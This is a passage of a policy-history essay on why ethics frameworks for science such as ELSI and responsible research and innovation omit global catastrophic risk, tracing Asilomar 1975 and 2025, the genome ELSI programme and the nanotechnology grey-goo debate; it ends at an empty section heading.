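# Global Catastrophic Risk and Responsible Research and Innovation: Why Ethics Frameworks for Science Omit Catastrophe, and Whether the Two Can Be Joined

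## What the frameworks cover, and what a global catastrophic risk is

Funders of science in Europe and North America ask researchers to consider how their work may affect society, as well as its scientific merit. Two families of frameworks guide them. Under the first, ELSI, a funder of a science also funds research on its ethical, legal and social implications. The second, responsible research and innovation (RRI), steers research while it is under way by considering its effects early and involving the public. Researchers who work under either framework commonly discuss privacy, fairness, consent and the environment, but seldom discuss whether a line of research could kill a large part of humanity. Dangers on that scale are studied in a separate literature on global catastrophic risk (GCR), and governments tend to leave them to security bodies.

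### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

*Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) defines a human-made GCR as one that could cause prolonged, large-scale loss of life worldwide and damage civilisation. This excludes a famine that kills millions of people in only one country, and a global stock-market crash that kills hardly anyone.

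A pandemic started by an engineered virus would qualify as a global catastrophic risk. For more than two decades, scientists have been able to build a complete viral genome from synthetic DNA. If an engineered virus infected a third of the world's eight billion people and killed a tenth of those infected, about 270 million people would die, and hospitals, food supplies and governments could fail in many countries at once.

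Asbestos is a serious harm but not a global catastrophic risk. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), René von Schomberg, an official in the European Commission's research directorate who wrote one of the founding texts of RRI, gives an estimate of 400,000 eventual deaths from asbestos in Europe alone. But these deaths are spread over many decades and at no point threaten the functioning of whole societies.

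The boundary of the category is imprecise, since Nathan and Hyams attach no number of deaths to their definition. They give data bias, economic transformation, bioethical questions and the placing of risks on particular communities as examples of "subcatastrophic or moral risks". But they also cite a "boring apocalypse", in which humanity gradually declines as its underlying weaknesses come to light. Economic upheaval could plausibly contribute to such a decline, even though they class economic transformation as subcatastrophic.

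A GCR also depends on probability, so a project can carry one even if it will almost certainly harm nobody. A hypothetical experiment with a one in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. No ethics committee would approve it if those deaths were certain. Yet 99,999 out of 100,000 such experiments would pass without incident, and the people who ran them would have good reason to think their critics had exaggerated. In practice nobody knows the probability that precisely, which makes it even harder to settle whether the risk is acceptable.

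Existential risk is the most severe kind of GCR, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A pandemic that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could probably rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everybody, because extinction also removes every later generation. On that view, even a small risk of extinction deserves much attention. But someone who rejects Parfit's comparison can still think that 270 million deaths are enough to justify including a question about catastrophic risk on a grant form.

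### ELSI

In a programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), lawyers, ethicists and social scientists study the consequences of a science while other people do the science. The Human Genome Project made the term popular, and Europeans often write ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications". Typical subjects are who may see a person's genetic data, whether an insurer may use them, and what exactly a tissue donor has agreed to. Morrison, Mourby and colleagues (2020), in *Governance of research consortia*, describe a common complaint that once a project hands its ethical questions to a dedicated team, its leaders can stop thinking about them and the questions become marginal.

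### Responsible research and innovation

RRI is partly an answer to that complaint. Its advocates hold that scientists, universities, companies and funders share the responsibility and cannot delegate it to an ethicist. In *Natural vs. genetically engineered microbiomes*, Cummings, Landreville and Kuzma (2025) write that scholars of science and technology, mostly in Europe, developed the framework in the early 2010s, and that American funders and policymakers have not widely adopted it. Adding catastrophic risk to RRI would therefore directly affect British and European laboratories but hardly affect American ones.

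There is no single agreed version of RRI. Von Schomberg defines it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society "become mutually responsive to each other" as they consider whether the innovation process and its marketable products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg bases these three criteria on European law. Acceptable products meet the EU's level of safety protection and comply with its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Sustainable products contribute to all three dimensions of development: economic, social and environmental. Desirable products serve aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality of life and equality between women and men.

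The means are technology assessment and foresight, the precautionary principle (authorities may act against a plausible harm before the proof is complete), ethical principles in design, better governance of innovation, and public engagement. None of these excludes catastrophe. Von Schomberg also praises a scheme by Mark Bedau and colleagues for protocells, which are cells that researchers would make from non-living components. The scheme marks six points at which developers should stop to consider ethical, social and regulatory issues. One could imagine similar stopping points for work on a pathogen.

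However, the failures von Schomberg chose as warnings are on a different scale. Monsanto pushed genetically modified soya onto the European market in the 1990s and met a public revolt. The Dutch government lost a 300-million-euro electronic patient record system over privacy concerns. European politicians rushed body scanners into airports before settling whether the intrusion was proportionate. The losses in these cases were money, privacy and trust. Asbestos and similar cases, which illustrate a lack of precaution and foresight, are the deadliest on the list.

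Von Schomberg's chapter does discuss misuse, but mainly as the concern of an earlier age. Early in the eighteenth century, the Portuguese priest Bartolomeu de Gusmão offered the king a flying machine and warned that criminals would use it to flee abroad. The king gave Gusmão the exclusive right to develop it and threatened imitators with death. This response assumed that everything depends on who controls the invention, and von Schomberg sees similar thinking in the policy of limiting nuclear weapons to a few "responsible" governments. He argues that modern innovations have many authors, so a modern Frankenstein's monster is more likely to be the unforeseen side effect of collective action than the work of a mad scientist. This is persuasive for genetically modified soya but much less so for a dangerous virus, because one person with access and bad intentions might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

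The chapter also mentions pandemics and security, which are among the "grand challenges" of the Lund Declaration, a 2009 European statement on the aims of research policy. It presents them as problems for science to solve and does not discuss the possibility that science might cause a pandemic.

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten took a different approach in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), which Cummings and colleagues call the most cited article on RRI. (Academics often prefer the shorter term "responsible innovation" and treat it as closely related to the Commission's RRI, though distinct from it.) Where von Schomberg starts from the values in a treaty, these three start from the qualities of a good process, and they name four. The British Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, EPSRC, drew on the advice of all three for its own version,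 AREA, whose letters stand for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The two line up closely. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten group their sample questions by product, process and purpose, but the questions sort fairly naturally under the four dimensions:

| Dimension (2013) | What researchers do | Sample questions | Step in AREA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Explore possible consequences before development has gone far | What other effects can we foresee? What might we never know? | Anticipate |
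| Reflexivity | Examine their own aims, assumptions and limits of knowledge | Why are we doing this? How do we know we are right? | Reflect |
| Inclusion | Bring in people other than experts | Who is taking part? Who will benefit? | Engage |
| Responsiveness | Change course when knowledge, circumstances or public values change | What are the alternatives? Who takes responsibility if things go wrong? | Act |

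Any of these questions could lead to a discussion of mass death, but none requires one. The same is true of AREA, which EPSRC last updated in January 2026 and which does not mention catastrophe, misuse or security. EPSRC wants applicants to explore possible impacts without trying to predict them, and gives "economic, social and environmental" as examples. It avoids being prescriptive and accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. Whether a project considers a catastrophic outcome therefore depends largely on whether someone working on it thinks of one. Anyone who does can pass on the warning, because EPSRC expects researchers to report concerns that the process raises and undertakes to alert government to emerging issues.

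*What is Responsible Research and Innovation and why is it important?*, a guide from AgriFoRwArdS CDT, a doctoral training centre in agricultural robotics, shows how narrow the exercise can become in practice. Its sample questions for the "anticipate" step include what systems a student needs for health and safety, ethical review, informed consent and data management. These questions may well be proportionate for farm robots, but a habit of asking them falls some way short of asking what the worst outcome could be.

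The European Commission's version of RRI is a list of six policy themes: public engagement, open access, gender equality, ethics, science education and governance. The Commission's *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2012) introduced them to the general public, and the online history encyclopedia EHNE traces them to a workshop in 2011. Neither safety nor security is on the list. Catastrophic risk would most likely fit under ethics, since NewHoRRIzon, a European project on RRI, interpreted that theme as going beyond legal compliance and the integrity of the individual researcher.

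Open access, one of the themes, can even increase catastrophic risk. It means publishing results early and for everyone, which is good for most science but may be wrong for a method of making a pathogen more contagious.

The list has also lost some of its standing. SwissCore's *RRI in Horizon Europe*, an analysis from before the EU's 2021–2027 research programme began, found that the Commission was breaking up the package and promoting its themes separately. Anyone who now wants to add catastrophic risk to "the EU's RRI framework" would first have to specify which remaining part they mean.

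### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of RRI is a response to a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, factories, laws, careers and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The Dutch patient records system is a small example. The government spent fifteen years on it and left the privacy questions until very late, when issues such as who owned the data had become hard to deal with, and in 2011 the senate voted the project down. Von Schomberg quotes a Nokia manager who said that correcting a service in operation typically costs a thousand times as much as correcting it in design. RRI therefore stresses starting early and keeping the ability to change course.

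The dilemma is worse for a GCR. Regulators learned about the dangers of asbestos from its victims, far too late for many of them but in time to protect others. An engineered pandemic might allow no such period of learning, because the first clear evidence of the danger could be the catastrophe itself. Prevention would then depend almost entirely on anticipation rather than responsiveness, and on people involved at the start of the process. Nathan and Hyams point out that, given Collingridge's argument, scientists who work on a technology in its early stages have more influence over it than they might first seem to have.

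### Biosafety, biosecurity and research ethics

Laboratories do have rules against dangerous outcomes, but those rules come from traditions older than RRI and separate from it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together EPSRC and Britain's six other research councils, sets out the main terms in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026. Biosafety covers the working practices and containment that prevent accidental exposure to an organism or its accidental release. "Biological security" covers measures against the misuse of biological materials, data or technologies. UKRI includes accidental misuse, whereas the more common term, biosecurity, usually refers to theft and deliberate misuse. Dual-use research of concern is work with a clear intended benefit that someone could easily misapply to do harm. Research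 ethics, in its everyday institutional sense, protects the people and animals that take part in a study.

The people who review a study of how a respiratory virus enters human cells can all do their jobs well without anyone estimating the chance that it causes a pandemic, or deciding whether that chance is low enough for the work to go ahead. A biosafety officer checks the air filters and protective suits. A biosecurity officer asks who has access to the freezer and whether the published method would help somebody build a weapon. The ethics committee checks whether the patients who gave the samples consented. A colleague with a background in RRI asks why the team chose this problem, who stands to gain and whether the public has had a say.

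Funders also use the word "security" in other senses, which causes some confusion. UKRI's general page on responsible innovation links to *National security and defence research*, which is about how universities can contribute to defence. "Trusted research" is about protecting intellectual property, sensitive work and staff from theft and foreign interference. UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation principles and expectations* presents it as a commitment separate from RRI and gives the two equal emphasis. A university could meet both sets of expectations in full and never consider whether its own research might set off a global catastrophe.

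### The claim to be tested

Nathan and Hyams write that "Frameworks such as RRI and ELSI do not cover GCR", and that where anyone does cover it, it tends to be as an aspect of security. They suggest that the frameworks may even be in tension with the governance of catastrophic risk, though they also see room for integration. Their claim that the frameworks omit GCR is a general observation, made in the discussion of an interview study with researchers in artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and they did not support it with a survey of the frameworks' texts.

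The texts mostly support the claim that ethics frameworks for science omit catastrophe. Von Schomberg's chapter, AREA and the Commission's list of themes do not name it, but their wording is too broad to exclude it. An applicant who wrote about pandemic risk under "anticipate" would be following EPSRC's instructions, though nothing in the frameworks would make an applicant do so.

UKRI's policy on misuse is the best evidence against the claim as it stands today. UKRI uses its application questions on ethics and RRI to check whether applicants have considered the risks of their research. Reviewers must judge whether the work is justified and whether applicants have considered alternatives enough, and UKRI can call in biosecurity experts or attach conditions to the grant. The policy's examples include changes to the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect, the computational design of disease-causing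 traits, and "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Some of that work could create a GCR, so British biology now uses an RRI question for part of the job that Nathan and Hyams found nobody doing.

UKRI's policy only partly addresses catastrophic risk. It has no separate category for catastrophe, so a study of a plant toxin falls under the same heading as a study of a virus with pandemic potential, and the policy gives only a general instruction to keep precautions in proportion to the risk. Applicants must show that the expected benefits significantly outweigh the risks, but UKRI assures them that declaring a misuse risk will not prejudice the decision and that it will fund work with suitable safeguards and oversight. It sets no level of possible harm above which it would refuse funding. The policy covers only biological and biomedical research,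 and includes artificial intelligence only where it overlaps with biology.

Why did people who set out to anticipate the effects of science say so little about the largest effects it could have? And can RRI be joined with work on global catastrophic risk without weakening the public deliberation that RRI exists to provide, or the secrecy and speed that security work sometimes needs?

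## Recombinant DNA and the Human Genome Project

Biologists were dividing up the dangers of their work before the terms ELSI and RRI existed. In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. This "recombinant DNA" could lead to discoveries and new drugs, such as insulin from engineered bacteria. But the researchers were terrified that they might accidentally create diseases (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*).

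### The moratorium and the 1975 conference

In July 1974 eleven scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al.), asking others in the field to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg led the group, which included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. No accident had yet happened, but according to *Trust in Science*, an article on the episode, they worried most about experiments with antibiotic resistance genes, bacterial toxins and sequences from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone can tell, researchers kept to the pause. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, regards the pause as in some ways a textbook case of precaution.

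The letter also called for an international meeting, and 155 people gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering the research, along with experts on its hazards, and did not ask governments to send official representatives. Sundaram notes that a few non-practising lawyers and one bioethicist attended.

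Science for the People, a movement of politically active scientists, objected that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their own field. In an open letter to the conference, the group compared the idea to "asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes" (quoted in Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024, *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*). The lawyers at the meeting gave the scientists a more practical reason to act, warning that if they did not take the lead in being careful, others would step in (Michigan Public, 2025).

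The participants agreed that most of the research should go ahead, provided that containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. At the lowest, staff wear laboratory coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at work. The highest requires airlocks, negative pressure, showers on leaving, and safety cabinets whose exhaust air is filtered or burned. The statement puts even more weight on biological barriers, which are bacteria and carriers of DNA that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. It also defers three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

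So Asilomar addressed one possible route to a catastrophe, the accidental release of an engineered pathogen. But the statement gives no probabilities or numbers of deaths, and describes early estimates of risk as "difficult and intuitive". It is also unclear whether the participants had anything like a global catastrophe in mind. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that scientists who wanted to control cancer should accept some risk. His remarks, quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, refer to a toll of five or ten people.

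### What the organisers left out

The Asilomar organisers knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that they ruled the subject out because they feared it would cause an alarmist overreaction. Their stated reason was that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. A statement accompanying the conference's declaration did mention biological warfare, but weakly and with large loopholes, and the Summary Statement never mentions weapons.

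The Biological Weapons Convention was a poor reason to stop worrying, because it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it and sent three scientists to Asilomar, while planning secret weapons work using the techniques discussed there.

Gene therapy was also missing from the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, argued that the organisers had defined recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means, a technical fix". In his account, they considered only the safety of the tools and excluded the research's purposes, long-term goals and possible abuses. Weiner is broadly right, although one of the five subject areas on the programme was "ethical and legal concerns". The organisers also narrowed the agenda deliberately. The 1973 meeting had discussed the social and ethical implications of using viruses for genetic engineering, and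 Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about these questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history, describes public debate in those years as largely about the genetic engineering of human beings.

There is a good case for the organisers' narrow agenda. A moratorium was holding up research, and they had to decide what containment would make it safe enough to resume. Biologists could answer that question with evidence, but they had no special authority on arms control or the ethics of altering human beings. A debate on all three subjects might well have ended without agreement, and discussing weapons at a conference in California would hardly have stopped a secret Soviet programme. The narrow agenda also produced results quickly. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the conference's recommendations, and an NIH committee reviewed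 experiments for safety.

This justifies the choice for a four-day meeting in 1975, but not as a lasting division of labour. The NIH committee took up gene therapy in 1983. The United States addressed the misuse of pathogen research much later, through separate security rules.

### How the ELSI programme began

In a 1979 article that Karabin and colleagues cite, Watson argued that the fears about recombinant DNA had been overblown and blamed "misguided egalitarianism" for the dispute. In 1988 he became head of the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete human DNA sequence, and told reporters that some of its budget would go to ethics.

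Karabin and colleagues dispute the claim, common in histories, that Watson's announcement was off the cuff. They note that the bioethicist Thomas Murray had called for funding of this kind at a congressional hearing Watson attended, and that Watson already had reason to fear what an anxious public might do to a large genetics project.

Watson's motives are disputed. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's working group, reported that Watson claimed to have wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna, 1995) found that people who had worked closely with Watson believed his commitment was sincere. Both accounts could be true, because a scientist may think ethical questions are important and still not want ethicists to slow the work down.

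The programme started in 1990 with branches at the NIH and the Department of Energy, the project's other American funder. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the programme's budget began at 3 per cent of the NIH's genome funds and reached 5 per cent in 1991, and that Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum in 1993. The NIH programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023; the 2023 figure is from ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The Department of Energy eventually closed its smaller programme.

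### Whether misuse was ever a theme

The programme's own lists of topics give a fairly clear answer. Dolan and colleagues reproduce the 1990s lists, and the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of the NIH that now runs the programme, has published later ones.

| Year | Document | Main themes | Misuse or large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Call for grant applications | Nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy and consent, reproductive decisions, medical practice and commercialisation | Past misuses of genetics, "especially eugenics" |
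| 1991 | Policy research priorities | When to introduce genetic tests, confidentiality, discrimination, ideas of disease and normality | Discrimination by employers and insurers |
| 1998 | Goals for 1998–2003 | Human genetic variation, health care, uses outside the clinic, philosophy and religion, race | No explicit mention |
| 2024 | List of sample topics | About 140 examples, from consent and data sharing to racism and the cost of care | Eugenics, and the misuse of genomic knowledge |
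| 2026 | Plan for renewed grants | Research design, health care, values and beliefs, organisations and systems | No explicit mention |

Misuse was therefore a concern from the start, and so, in one sense, was harm on an enormous scale. Eugenics had led to mass sterilisation in the United States and helped to inspire the Holocaust, and Dolan and colleagues cite these atrocities as part of the reason for the programme. But the programme's founders were worried about governments, employers and insurers using genetic information against people. None of the lists includes pathogens, weapons, pandemics or biosecurity.

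The programme's remit explains much of this. NIH's call for applications, *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (R01 Clinical Trial Optional)* (2025), asks for studies of "human genetic or genomic research". The NIH's institute for infectious diseases takes part in the call, but a study of an engineered virus would be unlikely to qualify. That limit is reasonable for a programme on the human genome. It became a problem when people treated ELSI as the general model for the ethics of a science, because they copied questions designed for a project that did not work on dangerous organisms. American funders did later ask for work on security under the ELSI label in synthetic biology, where researchers design and build organisms.

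Hanna's account of the early programme suggests that topics can also be neglected because people assume someone else is handling them. The programme's seven-member working group put privacy, fairness and the safety of genetic tests first, priorities that Hanna considers confined to a "civil liberties orientation". It gave little attention to commercial interests, though they were on its own list of topics, partly because members assumed that other staff were dealing with them. A dispute over gene patents then contributed to Watson's resignation. The organisers of Asilomar had less excuse for making a similar assumption about weapons, because they knew that their own participants were worried.

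A list of themes cannot show what every grant studied, but the programme's staff have analysed by topic the more than 600 awards it has made in 35 years. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) describes this analysis. The institute's advisers wanted to be sure it would identify gaps, so it may show whether anyone ever used ELSI money to study biological weapons or pandemics. For now, the programme seems likely to continue much as before, since NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposes only minor changes to the existing calls, mostly to simplify their language.

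### Influence without authority

Critics of ELSI usually say that its researchers worked alongside the science but had no power over it. Hanna considers this the programme's basic flaw, because it had no authority over policy and no clear way to pass its findings to anyone who did. A House of Representatives committee reached much the same conclusion in 1992. Academics could study a problem and publish their findings, but nobody in government had to respond.

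The programme then lost some of its influence. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned as chair of the working group and accused the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission and that its autonomy needed limits. After an outside evaluation that Collins had helped to commission, the remaining members resigned too. The sociologist Troy Duster, who had briefly replaced Andrews, thought it absurd to spend 95 per cent of the money on sequencing and 5 per cent on the consequences, and suggested an even split.

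Later programmes placed ELSI researchers inside scientific projects, but this did not necessarily give them more say. Karabin and colleagues examine a $30 million study of screening for hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder that causes the body to store too much iron. The study began in 2000, and the NIH decided in advance which questions the ELSI team would ask and when. The team could survey how people felt about being screened, but could not effectively question whether the study should proceed. Even so, the results helped persuade medical bodies to recommend against screening the whole population.

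Defenders of the programme reply that it was never supposed to be a regulator. Dolan and colleagues point out that before it existed, policymakers had almost no literature to use on the social effects of a new technology. They think it would be a mistake to demand that each grant change a policy, though they want the programme to do more to get its findings used. They also credit ELSI research with contributing to the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics, which had argued that DNA could be patented.

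These are real achievements, but the law on discrimination came eighteen years after the programme began. Influence that slow is of little use against an experiment that might start a pandemic, because someone would need the power to stop the work beforehand. Adding catastrophe to the list of ELSI topics would have produced useful research, but it would not have given anyone that power.

### Asilomar fifty years later

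In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy gathered about 300 people from six continents at the same conference centre for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The programme included the subjects that the organisers had kept out in 1975. Inf'OGM's *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) lists five themes: pathogen research and biological weapons, artificial intelligence and biotechnology, synthetic cells, biotechnologies "beyond conventional containment", and the framing of biotechnology's futures. Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the “Spirit of Asilomar”* reports that the guests included policymakers, people from industry, artists and members of civil society groups.

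Despite the wider guest list, 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed an open statement during the meeting that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that the signatories opposed self-regulation by scientists and described some technologies as "existential threats". Science for the People had demanded public control in 1975. The signatories combined that demand with a warning about catastrophe, which shows that the two concerns can belong to the same argument.

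The meeting's main products were short statements, called "entreaties", on subjects such as mirror life, governance and responsible innovation. Participants drafted them and then revised them after going home. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the university published and archived each entreaty endorsed by at least 10 per cent of those attending. An entreaty could therefore be published without majority support, and none is binding.

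The day after the meeting, Stanford's Hoover Institution and the OECD held a workshop for 50 scholars, officials and industry leaders. Its title used the RRI terms "responsible innovation" and "anticipatory governance", and its subjects included pathogen research and biological weapons.

The 1975 conference led to federal guidelines within about a year, whereas its 2025 successor produced a collection of separate appeals. The wider agenda in 2025 may partly explain the difference, but the circumstances were also very different. In 1975 the participants wanted to end a moratorium on their own research, and the NIH, which funded much of it, was ready to turn their recommendations into rules.

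## Nanotechnology and self-replicating machines

Unlike the genome ethics programme, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre) started with a catastrophic scenario. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he also warned that the technology could destroy life on Earth. In 2003 Congress addressed this danger in a law on nanotechnology research, but a few years later hardly anyone who studied the social side of nanotechnology was working on the danger.

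### Grey goo

Drexler proposed machines called molecular assemblers, which would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. This would make manufacturing very cheap but accidents very dangerous. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust in days, and he concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Most people call this scenario grey goo. In a passage reprinted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Drexler explains that the machines need be neither grey nor gooey, and that the name emphasizes that something could wipe out all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. The technical name, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is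 "global ecophagy".

The speed comes from doubling. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, and it and all its copies each make one new copy every hour. After 100 hours the machines would weigh about a trillion tonnes, comparable to the mass of all living things. Real machines would run short of energy and raw materials well before then, but even much slower replication could leave little time to respond.

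In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider public with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce dangerous things that copy themselves. He also thought that small groups could misuse them without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. Drexler, by contrast, thought that somebody would develop assemblers anyway, so the United States and its allies should work on them vigorously.

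### Could anyone build an assembler?

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) and campaigned for federal funding of nanotechnology. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

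Drexler and Smalley then argued by letter in *Nanotechnology*, a Chemical & Engineering News feature introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them, any more than enzymes or ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) do. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, it had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler answered that he was describing a factory, in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together so that only the intended reactions took place. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

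Neither Smalley nor Drexler won the debate. Smalley was right that Drexler had calculations but no working device, but this did not justify his conclusion that such a machine could never exist. The New Atlantis (2004) held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. The point about water also does little to remove the danger, since bacteria depend on water and cannot make steel, yet they copy themselves and kill people.

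Smalley worried about public opinion as well as chemistry. He had read 30 essays by Houston school pupils, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons off the agenda for a similar reason. Drexler replied that false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash.

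By then Drexler had moved away from grey goo. His letters describe factories with no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and in 2004 he published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he calls the scenario an "obsolete distraction". But he did not withdraw the rest of his warning. The same article says that advanced nanotechnologies raise serious concerns, and it quotes a newspaper report that named powerful non-replicating weapons as a far greater danger than grey goo.

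### What Congress asked for

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the date of the magazine that carried the letters. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five federal agencies. Congress required a research programme on ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns, including artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity, and told the new interdisciplinary research centres to include work on these concerns. It also called for this research to be integrated with the science "insofar as possible", and for regular public discussion through citizens' panels and similar events. A separate centre was to study nanotechnology's implications and anticipate problems.

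On paper, this was closer than the genome programme to what advocates of RRI later wanted, although Congress set no minimum share of the budget for it.

The Act also ordered a one-time study of whether the "responsible development of nanotechnology" needed standards, guidelines or strategies. Congress listed six subjects that the study had to include, starting with self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into natural environments. The others were encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and artificial intelligence. Congress has since changed the timetable for reviews of the programme but kept the clause on self-replicating machines.

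A second study was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was a technically feasible way to manufacture things. In self-assembly, molecules fall into place by themselves, as they do when water freezes. Drexler's machines would put them in chosen positions, so Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) complained that Congress had asked about the wrong process.

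### What the National Academies concluded

The National Research Council, which carries out such studies for the National Academies, answered both requests in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee reprinted the list of six subjects in an appendix, but the chapter on responsible development concentrates on the toxicity of nanomaterials and does not discuss self-replicating machines or their release. The committee found some evidence of harm to laboratory animals but too little data to assess the risk rigorously. It concluded that more research was needed, along with some precautions in the meantime. It acknowledged that ethical and social questions were not central to its deliberations.

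The committee examined feasibility more fully, and chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well as self-assembly. It judged self-assembly practical for simple materials and devices but probably not for complicated products, because errors accumulate. If one join in a million fails, a product with a thousand joins will almost always work, but one with ten million will have about ten faults.

The committee wrote that the arguments for Drexler's proposals used accepted science, but that the necessary tools did not exist and nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the capabilities the proposed systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was a fair reading of the evidence, and it did not support Smalley's claim that such systems were impossible.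 But the committee did not ask what precautions, if any, the uncertainty about their capabilities called for.

### What researchers studied instead

Nanomaterials were already in hundreds of products, and there were good reasons to worry about them. Two teams had put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary carbon particles. Yet publications on other very fine particles, such as carbon black, outnumbered those on the toxicity of engineered nanomaterials by about a hundred to one. At a workshop for the study, the head of the federal coordination office reported that agencies had allocated $38.5 million to environmental, health and safety research and $42.6 million to ethical and legal issues and public communication, together 8 per cent of federal nanotechnology funding (National Research Council). Environmental Defense, a campaign group,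 wanted at least $100 million a year for research on the risks.

Social scientists studied public attitudes, partly because many researchers feared a repeat of the revolt against genetically modified food. In a 2004 survey of 1,536 Americans, 52 per cent had heard nothing about nanotechnology, but 40 per cent expected its benefits to outweigh its risks. In a separate survey of 706 people, respondents worried most about losing privacy and least about self-replicating robots. Participants in discussion groups run by the social scientist Jane Macoubrie considered military uses, including a possible arms race, the most important danger. Smalley's fear that grey goo would turn the public against the field therefore seems to have been exaggerated, at least for adults.

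The same priorities appear about a decade later in the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Nanotechnology*, whose main topics include the safety of nanomaterials and public attitudes.

### Nordmann's argument against speculation

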